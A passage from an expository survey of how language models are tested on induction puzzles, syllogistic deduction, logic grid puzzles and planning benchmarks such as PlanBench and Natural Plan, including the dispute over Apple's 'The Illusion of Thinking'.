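Another successful approach resembles SolverLearner. The Decoder describes a system from the company Poetiq that has GPT-5.2 write a program for each task, runs the program, checks the result and corrects any errors. The system then combines several independent runs. It can check each program against the task's example pairs, which any correct program must reproduce. As with any series, passing this check doesn't guarantee that the program is right about the next case.

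The 2026 results show that computers can now solve most induction puzzles in this format, including kinds that no leading system could solve in March 2025. They tell us less about language models in general, because the competition entries were built for these puzzles. The network with 76 million parameters solved more than a third of the tasks on the public leaderboard, though it is about a hundredth the size of the Llama model that failed the number series and cannot hold much general knowledge. ARC Prize will not use ARC-AGI-2 in its official competition again. The benchmark's successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the fixed grids with interactive environments.

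## Syllogisms and other tests of deduction

The greenhouse argument about ferns and flowers is a categorical syllogism. Aristotle described this type of argument in the fourth century BC, and psychologists and AI researchers still use it to test deduction. Each of its three statements relates two classes of things in one of four ways:

| Type | Statement | True when |
|---|---|---|
| A | All S are P | Nothing is in S but outside P |
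| E | No S are P | Nothing is in both S and P |
| I | Some S are P | At least one thing is in both S and P |
| O | Some S are not P | At least one thing is in S but outside P |

In the conclusion, S is the subject and P is the predicate. A third class, the middle term or M, appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. M can come first or second in each premise, which gives four arrangements that logicians call figures. With four types for each premise and four figures, there are 64 premise pairs. Each pair can have any of the four types of conclusion, so there are 256 forms.

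A form is valid if no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. A computer can check this by going through every situation. Anything that belongs to at least one of the three classes is one of seven kinds, such as "in S and M but not in P". Each kind either exists or doesn't, so there are 2⁷ = 128 situations to check.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this valid example:

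- All birds have feathers.
- Robins are birds.
- Therefore robins have feathers.

A robin without feathers would have to be either a bird without feathers, which the first premise rules out, or a robin that is not a bird, which the second rules out. Their invalid example has a conclusion that is just as easy to believe:

- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore roses are flowers.

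All three statements are true, but the third does not follow from the others. The premises do not establish that roses are flowers, since many things that need water are not flowers. Poddar and colleagues give another example with the same form but different words, in which all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, but mice are not insects.

### Whether every class has members

The answer key for a syllogism test depends on a convention about empty classes. Suppose someone argues that all hairy animals are mammals and all unicorns are hairy animals, so some unicorns are mammals. Traditional logicians assume that every class has members, which makes the argument valid. Modern logicians follow the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole and read the second premise as "if anything is a unicorn, it is a hairy animal". The argument is then invalid, because if there are no unicorns, both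 premises are still true but the conclusion is false, since "some" means that at least one exists.

Of the 256 forms, 24 are valid under the traditional convention and 15 under the modern one. Traditional logic ignores 19 of the 128 situations, those in which at least one class is empty. Nine forms are valid only under the traditional convention, because those 19 situations include all the ones in which their premises are true and their conclusion is false.

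Most researchers have not told the solver whether to assume that classes have members. *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited* (2024), a review, found that nearly all earlier work made this assumption implicitly, and it recommends that future datasets state the assumption. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) states it in a benchmark covering all 256 forms. The choice also affects automatic checking. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model translates each argument into logical formulas and a theorem prover decides whether it is valid. With the standard modern translation, a prover rejects the nine disputed forms unless someone adds premises saying that the classes have members.

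*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the convention matters. It tested language models on the 24 forms in English and Chinese, using 100 sets of terms in which the subject class had members and 100 in which it was empty, for a total of 9,600 syllogisms. GPT-5 scored 100% by the modern key and 62.5% (15 of 24) by the traditional one, because it accepted the 15 undisputed forms and rejected the other nine every time.

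The reverse pattern is harder to interpret. Because the test contains no forms that are invalid under both conventions, a model that answers "valid" every time scores 100% by the traditional key and 62.5% by the modern one. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, got exactly those scores in English. Zang and colleagues take high traditional scores as a sign that a model follows traditional logic, but the scores could equally come from a tendency to answer "valid". GPT-5's result is better evidence of a consistent convention, because a model that always gave the same answer could not have produced it.

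Some models switched between conventions. In English, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% by the modern answer key when the subject class had members, but 64% when it was empty. One might expect the opposite, because the traditional inference fails when the class is empty, and the prompt asked the model to consider whether it was empty.

### The content effect

The argument about roses is tempting because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this influence of meaning on logical judgement the content effect, or belief bias when it comes from how believable the conclusion is. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid syllogisms because the conclusions were unbelievable, though this effect was weaker.

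Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024, first released in 2022). To avoid contamination, they wrote new syllogisms, 48 with conclusions that fitted common beliefs and 48 with conclusions that contradicted them. Half of each group were valid. Further versions used nonsense words. In the main human sample, 625 people each judged only one syllogism, so practice could not affect the results.

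The people and all the main models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2, were more accurate when a conclusion's validity matched its believability. Most of the effect came from accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and most models depended more on the logic. Using nonsense words removed the influence of belief but not every bias, since GPT-3.5 and another model, Chinchilla, strongly tended to call nonsense arguments valid regardless of their form.

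Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, a deduction puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choices are D and 7, because the rule is broken if the D has a number other than 3 behind it or if the 7 has a D behind it. People often choose the 3, but turning it over doesn't help because the rule allows any letter behind a 3.

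The task gets easier when the rule is familiar, such as one that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The solver then needs to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In the study, both people and models tended to do better with realistic rules, but the people did not score significantly above chance overall. The larger models generally beat them and showed a different pattern of errors, so a model can share a human bias without reaching its answers in the same way.

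### Early errors on all 64 premise pairs

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, gave models two premises and asked what followed. This allowed nine answers, whereas judging a finished argument allows only two. The nine were "nothing follows" and eight conclusions about the two classes that the premises did not share, in either order. The researchers filled each of the 64 premise pairs with 30 sets of unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, to keep beliefs about the terms from influencing the answers. They compared the models' answers with those of 139 people in an earlier experiment.

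Of the 64 pairs, 27 lead to a conclusion and 37 do not. The count of 27 again depends on every class having members, and falls to 22 without that assumption. On the 27 pairs, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. But the models almost never answered "nothing follows", so they scored close to zero on the other 37. Across all 64 pairs, the best model's average would have been about 32%.

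Given the premises that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people concluded that no artists are chemists. This does not follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. Only 3% gave the answer in the key, that some chemists are not artists. That answer assumes that some bakers exist. Under the modern convention, which does not assume this, the correct response is "nothing follows".

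These results come from models that predate the spread of reasoning models. Eisape and colleagues asked the PaLM 2 models to think step by step, but the models had received no extra training to follow instructions or to reason at length.

### What reasoning models changed

Later studies mostly find that the content effect shrinks when a model reasons before answering. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms built from the 64 premise pairs. They measured the effect separately for valid and invalid arguments and took the average:

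CE = ½ [(VP − VI) + (II − IP)]

Here VP is the accuracy on valid arguments with plausible conclusions, VI on valid arguments with implausible ones, II on invalid arguments with implausible conclusions, and IP on invalid arguments with plausible ones. A value of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means that it determines every answer.

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it got 100% of the valid arguments right if the conclusion was plausible and 60.9% if it was not. For invalid arguments, it scored 98.0% with implausible conclusions and 67.5% with plausible ones. The average of the two gaps was 34.8 percentage points, which fell to 9.6 when the model reasoned step by step. In Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, the average gap fell from 21.3 points to 1.4.

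Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity when it judged arguments valid, subtracted the average when it judged them invalid, and treated the difference as a direction representing validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The similarity between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction to the model's activity could change its judgement of validity, so the overlap seems to be at least part of the cause.

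Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and found an average bias of 10.8 percentage points. Their measure compares accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree with accuracy where they conflict. Unlike the formula above, it does not treat valid and invalid arguments separately, and the two groups were badly unbalanced. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words, which the researchers counted as unbelievable. Their published totals imply the following numbers:

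| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Logic and belief agree for the 18 valid believable arguments and the 64 invalid unbelievable ones. A model that rejected every argument would get 78% of these right but only 26% of those where they conflict, giving it an apparent bias of 52 points even though its answers don't depend on believability. A tendency to reject arguments probably explains much of the variation in bias between the weaker models. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest bias, at 46.9 points, and accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of them and had a bias of −13.7 points.

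The results for the best models are more reliable, because either problem can have little effect when nearly every answer is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% overall and was one of four models with biases below 2 points.

Answer keys can be unbalanced in a simpler way, when every item has the same answer. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 5,000 Japanese syllogisms in which every argument is valid and every conclusion contradicts common beliefs. The right answer is always "yes", so a program that printed only that word would score 100%. GPT-5-mini scored 99.7%. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% at its medium reasoning setting and 69.2% at its minimum. On more than 300 belief-conflicting items from another dataset, GPT-5-mini scored 91.9%.

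A shared task at SemEval, an annual competition for language-processing systems, made the content effect part of the score in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The score equals the accuracy when there is no content effect. Otherwise, the penalty depends heavily on whether the content effect (CE) is expressed in percentage points or as a fraction. An effect of ten percentage points divides the accuracy by about 3.4 if CE is written as 10, but by only 1.1 if it is written as 0.1.

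### Exam questions and generated proofs

A syllogism has only two premises, and there are few enough forms that a model could learn them all, so researchers also use longer problems. LogiQA 2.0 (Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses logic questions from standardised exams. The solver reads a short passage and answers a multiple-choice question about it, such as which conclusion must be true. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) notes that Liu and colleagues also recast the questions as an inference task, in which the solver judges whether a statement follows from a text.

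As with any multiple-choice test, marking is easy, but difficulty is harder to control because it depends on how many conditions the passage contains, how clearly they are written and how tempting the wrong options are. No setting adjusts each of these separately.

Outside knowledge can also help or mislead a solver. Suppose a passage says that everything in a clinic's fridge is a vaccine and that the insulin is in the fridge. It follows that the insulin is a vaccine, but a solver who knows some medicine may hesitate to choose that option. If the passage were about flu vaccines instead, the same knowledge would suggest the right answer without any deduction. One way to estimate this effect is to remove the passages and see how often a model still answers correctly. With four options, guessing gives 25%, and a score well above that would point to outside knowledge, clues in the options or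 contamination.

Generated proofs avoid most of this by using invented words and rules. A program might produce the following problem:

- Every wug is a dax.
- Every dax is blue.
- Everything that is blue and round is heavy.
- Max is a wug, and Max is round.
- Is Max heavy?

The solver can conclude that Max is a dax, then that Max is blue, and finally that Max is heavy. The proof has a depth of three because each of its three steps applies a rule. The program can make the problem harder by lengthening the chain or adding rules that don't lead to the conclusion. Because the program built the proof, it has the correct answer and can check each step of a model's proof as well as the final answer.

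These tests also need a convention for statements that the rules neither prove nor disprove. If "Max is cold" is such a statement, the answer is "false" when the test treats everything unproved as false, and "unknown" otherwise. The invented vocabulary is another drawback. Nguyen and colleagues object that JFLD, a Japanese dataset of this kind, cannot assess reasoning in realistic settings because its sentences are so unnatural.

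A model may also score well on generated proofs by learning patterns in how the program writes them. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, which showed that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, could learn to imitate logical reasoning over ordinary sentences. They also cite a 2022 study by Schlegel and colleagues, which found that transformers often learned superficial patterns instead of logical principles. A model trained on one generator's problems should therefore also be tested on problems from another.

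### Logic grid puzzles

Lin and colleagues' own benchmark, ZebraLogic, consists of 1,000 puzzles about people in a row of houses. One example has three houses, whose occupants differ in name, drink and hobby. The names are Arnold, Eric and Peter, the drinks are milk, water and tea, and the hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
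3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Someone lives to the left of the milk drinker by clue 4, so the milk drinker cannot be in the first house. Clue 6 rules out the second house, so the milk drinker is in the third, and is Eric by clue 2. The cook must then be in the second house. Arnold cannot be in the first or third house, so he is the cook and drinks water. Peter is therefore in the first house and drinks tea. He cannot be the photographer, so he is the gardener and Eric is the photographer.

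Each step here follows directly from what came before. In harder puzzles, the solver may have to assume something, follow its consequences to a contradiction and then go back. The researchers measure difficulty by the number of possible grids, which is (N!)ᴹ for N houses and M attributes. This is 216 for the example above and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes. They also measure it by the average number of contradictions that Z3, a standard logic-solving program, reaches before it finds the solution.

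To create a puzzle, a program fills in a grid at random, writes down clues that are true of it and then removes clues while a solver confirms that only one solution remains. A model gets credit only if every cell is right. The scores below are percentages of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of possible grids:

| Model | All | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
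| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

These models date from early 2025 or before, and only the first two are reasoning models. The researchers took the best of three runs for o1, which may explain its small lead over DeepSeek-R1, but the gap between these two and the rest is far too large to explain that way. o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle on average, compared with about 540 reasoning tokens for GPT-4o.

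Lin and colleagues call the fall in accuracy on larger puzzles a "curse of complexity" and suggest that it reflects inherent constraints on the models' reasoning. One of their own experiments makes the limit look less fixed. When GPT-4o attempted each puzzle 128 times, at least one attempt was right for 69.1% of the puzzles, although a majority vote raised its score only to 37.6%. The researchers treat the higher figure as a theoretical ceiling, because they assume that someone who already knows the answer picks the right attempt. But each puzzle has only one solution, so any grid that fits all the clues must be correct, and a simple program could reach the same 69.1% by checking the attempts against the clues.

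### Validity and everyday argument

A common objection to all these tests is that people rarely argue this way. Everyday premises are uncertain, speakers leave out what they expect others to know, and new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. The psychologist Ruth Byrne demonstrated the last point in 1989. When people read that Lisa studies late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write, they readily conclude that she studies late in the library. They are less willing to conclude this when they also read that she studies late in the library if it stays open.

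The conclusion still follows formally, because adding a premise cannot make a valid argument invalid. But people sensibly take the new sentence as a hint that the library might be closed. They would get the question wrong on a test of deduction because they used what they know about libraries.

The content effect may have a similar explanation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that relying on beliefs may help people draw more accurate conclusions in the situations they usually face, and help models predict text, most of which is believable. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models were both sensitive to seemingly unimportant changes in everyday problems about cause and effect. Anyone who takes that sensitivity as proof that models do not really reason would have to conclude the same about people.

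Despite this objection, certainty is useful because it makes exact scoring possible. Once a test states its conventions, a computer can determine whether a syllogism is valid by checking 128 situations, and a solver can confirm that a grid puzzle has only one answer. Nobody has to judge how convincing an argument is. To score the library question as an everyday argument, researchers would first have to agree on how likely the library is to be closed and how likely Lisa is to work elsewhere.

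Setting beliefs aside is also a useful skill. A lawyer must work out what a contract implies even if its terms seem foolish, and a scientist must derive predictions from a theory that may be false. Nguyen and colleagues name law, healthcare and scientific research as fields where accepting a conclusion because it sounds right could do serious harm.

A model that judges validity well may still be able to judge plausibility. Poddar and colleagues also compared their models' answers with a second answer key, which recorded whether each conclusion was believable. The best models matched it only about 52% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the models struggled to judge plausibility. But the prompt had asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and a model that answered this correctly for all 160 syllogisms would have matched the second key 51% of the time.

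## Multistep search and other tests of planning

In a planning problem, the order of the actions is part of the answer, because each action has to be possible when it is taken. Someone solving a logic grid puzzle, by contrast, can fill in the cells in any order, because only the finished grid counts.

### States, actions and goals

A formal planning problem consists of states, actions, a starting state and a goal. A state lists everything that is true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the solver can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the solver takes that action and the goal holds at the end.

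Block stacking, which AI researchers call Blocksworld, usually has four actions. In the instructions that *ARBOR* (2026) gives to models, the solver can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another, put a block down, or stack it on another. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the solver is not holding it. If a red block is on a blue one, unstacking red works as follows:

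| | Facts |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The hand is empty; red is on blue; red is clear |
| Becomes true | The hand holds red; blue is clear |
| Becomes false | The hand is empty; red is on blue; red is clear |

The earlier puzzle with a red, a blue and a green block took three moves. In this notation, the same solution has six actions: unstack red from blue, put red down, pick up blue, stack blue on green, pick up red, and stack red on blue.

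A program can check this plan without being able to find one. It starts with a list of the facts that are true at the beginning. For each action, it checks that the preconditions are on the list, removes the facts that become false and adds the ones that become true. After the last action, it checks that the goal is on the list. If a plan began by picking up blue, the program would reject it at once, because blue has red on top of it. The program doesn't need an answer key, so it can accept any valid plan.

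Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the possible facts and actions, and another gives the problem's objects, starting state and goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). A planner is a program that reads both files and searches for a plan.

### Long plans and hard choices

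Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements: six with all three in one tower, six with a tower of two beside a single block, and one with every block on the table. Four blocks have 73, five have 501, and ten have nearly 59 million. A planner cannot examine every arrangement in a large problem, so it needs a way to decide which to ignore.

A plan can be easy to find even when there are many possible arrangements. In Blocksworld, a solver can put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, without looking ahead. With five blocks, this takes at most eight moves, or 16 actions. Finding the shortest plan is harder, because the solver has to work out which blocks can go straight to their final places.

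The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with n discs of different sizes stacked on the first and the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc can move only when all the others are on the spare peg. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, the solver needs T(n − 1) moves to clear the largest disc, one to move it, and another T(n − 1) to put the others back on top:

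T(n) = 2·T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs and 1,023 with ten, but a solver who knows the pattern never has to choose between moves. Every other move takes the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed direction. The moves in between are forced, because only one legal move doesn't use the smallest disc.

By contrast, the trip through London, Bucharest and Reykjavik in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues is a short plan that takes some search. The flights allow two of the six possible orders, and only one of those fits the meeting with the friend. Ten cities would have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

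### How small errors add up

Someone who knows exactly what to do can still slip while doing it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives the following chances of success:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
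| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A solver that gets each step right 99.9% of the time usually solves the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs and almost always fails with 12. On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse, although the solver's accuracy per step is the same at every size.

This makes the results of Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, harder to interpret. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles of adjustable size, and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. They hypothesized that a model using a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually, while one matching patterns would fail abruptly. But they also give the formula above for the Tower of Hanoi, which predicts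 abrupt failure even for a solver that follows the right algorithm and rarely makes a mistake. They define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, but every falling curve has such a point, so finding it does not show that accuracy collapsed.

The formula is only a rough guide, since a solver can correct mistakes it notices and may make errors more often if it loses track. Still, it shows why failure on a long planning task is hard to interpret. The solver may not have found a plan, may have made a mistake while carrying one out, or may have run out of room to write it down.

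*LEAD* (2026) describes one way to tell some of these failures apart. The prompt contains the best strategy for the puzzle, so the model does not have to find it. The model writes each move and the state after it. A move that departs from the strategy is an error in choosing moves, while a correct move followed by a wrong state is an error in tracking the pieces.

### PlanBench and its disguised version

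PlanBench, by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, is one of the most common planning benchmarks for language models. Corrêa and colleagues note that its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and that none needs more than 16 steps. A model could therefore produce a valid plan for every problem by first putting all the blocks on the table.

Early models still did poorly, and Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models could not keep track of how actions change a state. Hendrycks and colleagues make planning worth 1% of their total score and set a pass mark of 90% on both PlanBench's Blocksworld and another benchmark, Natural Plan. GPT-4 (2023) did not earn that 1%, but GPT-5 (2025) did.

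PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of the block puzzles but changes the names. The rule for unstacking, for example, might become "you can glorp one object from another only if the first is mirf". This version is no harder for a planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of the names. A language model was probably trained on many ordinary block puzzles, so a lower score on Mystery Blocksworld suggests that it relied on familiar words. The test is not conclusive, though, because meaningless names also make the rules harder to follow, as they would for a person.

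Corrêa and colleagues used both kinds of naming on a much harder set of problems. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and a checking program tested every plan. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced all names with random strings. The numbers of tasks solved were:

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
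|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the tasks hurts newer models less. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks when they were disguised, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Part of the remaining loss may come from the extra reading and writing, since Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens on disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

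Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from the structure of the rules, and never recognised the other four. It lost seven tasks in each group. This is fairly strong evidence that its planning does not depend on recognising the puzzle, because if it had relied on remembering similar puzzles, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognise.

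Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner depends partly on which domains the researchers chose. It solved 44 of the 45 tasks in Childsnack, where no planner solved more than 31. In Rovers, it solved only 16, while the planner LAMA solved 34. Difficulty may not explain all of this unevenness, since Huang, Zhang and colleagues found signs of two separate planning abilities in smaller open models (*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, 2026).

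Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, also measured whether the plans were as short as possible. In most of their Blocksworld problems, the solver had to dig out certain goal blocks, each from a different tower, and stack them. The number of actions in the shortest plan was

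C = Σ 2·d(b) + 2(m − 1)

where m is the number of goal blocks and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. Clearing a covering block takes two actions, and so does stacking each goal block after the first. Three goal blocks with 3, 4 and 5 blocks on top of them therefore take 24 + 4 = 28 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. It also did so when the researchers rewrote the puzzle as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or stacking. In that version, it failed occasionally from about 90 goal blocks and consistently beyond 150.

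These problems are easier than their size suggests because no tower contains two goal blocks, so clearing each goal block and then stacking them gives a shortest plan. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. The 21% is hard to reconcile with their statement that the model's successful plans in the simpler version were never longer than necessary. If it solved about 58% of those problems but only 21% with a shortest plan, most of its valid plans were too long.

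The planners did much worse in this study. One that guarantees the shortest plans solved nothing, and LAMA began to fail at about 25 goal blocks. But the first planner had a 60-second time limit, whereas Corrêa and colleagues gave their planners 30 minutes per task.

### Natural Plan

*NATURAL PLAN* (2024) objects that classical planning tests are not practical and often use templates instead of natural language. Its benchmark has three tasks: finding a time when several people can meet, visiting friends around a city when each is available, and arranging a trip through several cities. The trip item from Hendrycks and colleagues is of the third kind.

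Scores on both benchmarks appear in La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. They ran each model alone and then in a system where the model translates the problem into PDDL, corrects the translation and passes it to a planner. The percentages below are averages over three runs of 50 problems:

| Test | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
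|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| PlanBench, logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| PlanBench, Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| PlanBench, disguised logistics | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Natural Plan, calendars | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Natural Plan, meetings | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Natural Plan, trips | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

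Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 84% on all three tasks, so these tests no longer separate the strongest models well. GPT-5.4's 5.3% on trip planning is odd because the older GPT-5 had passed the 90% mark that Hendrycks and colleagues set for Natural Plan, and GPT-5.4 did well on the other two tasks. The low score may come from how the researchers ran the model or how it worded its answers, so it is weak evidence about its ability to plan.

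The marking is also less certain than in a pure PDDL test. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that such judgements are brittle. Such a judge could reject a correct plan because it differs from the reference, whereas a program that replays the actions would accept it.

La Malfa and colleagues add that Natural Plan's tasks are closer to constraint satisfaction than to planning. The solver must find dates and an order that meet every condition, much as in a logic grid puzzle, and the conditions stay the same throughout. In Blocksworld, by contrast, each action changes what the solver can do next. A composite score that counts Natural Plan as planning may therefore count much the same ability twice, once under planning and once under deduction.

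### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies to it

The best-known dispute about planning tests began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, checker jumping and river crossing. In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

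"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. Each model answered 25 times at each size, the main models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. In river crossing, the models mostly failed with three pairs of passengers, although the solution has only 11 moves.

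As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size as without it.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen pointed out that river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen also noted that they had asked for the shortest plan in Blocksworld, although the simulator accepted any valid plan, which is much easier to find.

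Lawsen's main objection concerned the length of the answers. Some models had written that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer short, and a simulator would mark such an answer as a failure. In a small trial, Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They did so with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

The token limit cannot explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, listing the moves for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and a 64,000-token limit allows up to 12 discs. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well below 12 discs and suggested that they were choosing to stop early.

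Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that left out the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 discs. They reported that with eight discs, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. This is good evidence of real errors, because a model that was only shortening its output would have produced a short list of correct moves.

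Compounding errors do not seem to explain the whole collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. If it solved 95% of those 31-move puzzles, it got about 99.8% of individual moves right. A first error at around the 40th move in larger puzzles suggests a rate closer to 97.5%, so each move apparently became less reliable as the number of discs grew.

Later experiments tested both of Lawsen's main objections. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, continuing from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still struggled from about eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested up to eight discs, with a limit of 30,000 tokens that no answer reached.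 So output length was not the main problem for puzzles of this size.

The river crossing results changed much more. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three. This makes sense because a boat for four allows a very simple plan. One actor and agent stay in the boat and take the other pairs across one by one, so every actor is always with their own agent. This plan takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but requires no search, whereas few sequences work with five pairs and three seats, so the solver has to look for one.

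Both sides were partly right. The reasoning models of early 2025 made errors when they worked through long plans step by step without a program, even when they were given the procedure. But many of them could write a correct program for the same puzzle. Such programs are common in textbooks and online, so writing one is better evidence that a model knows the procedure than that it could discover it.

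Newer models have gone well beyond those lengths on other problems. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right would have had about three chances in 100 million of getting them all right.

### SokoBench

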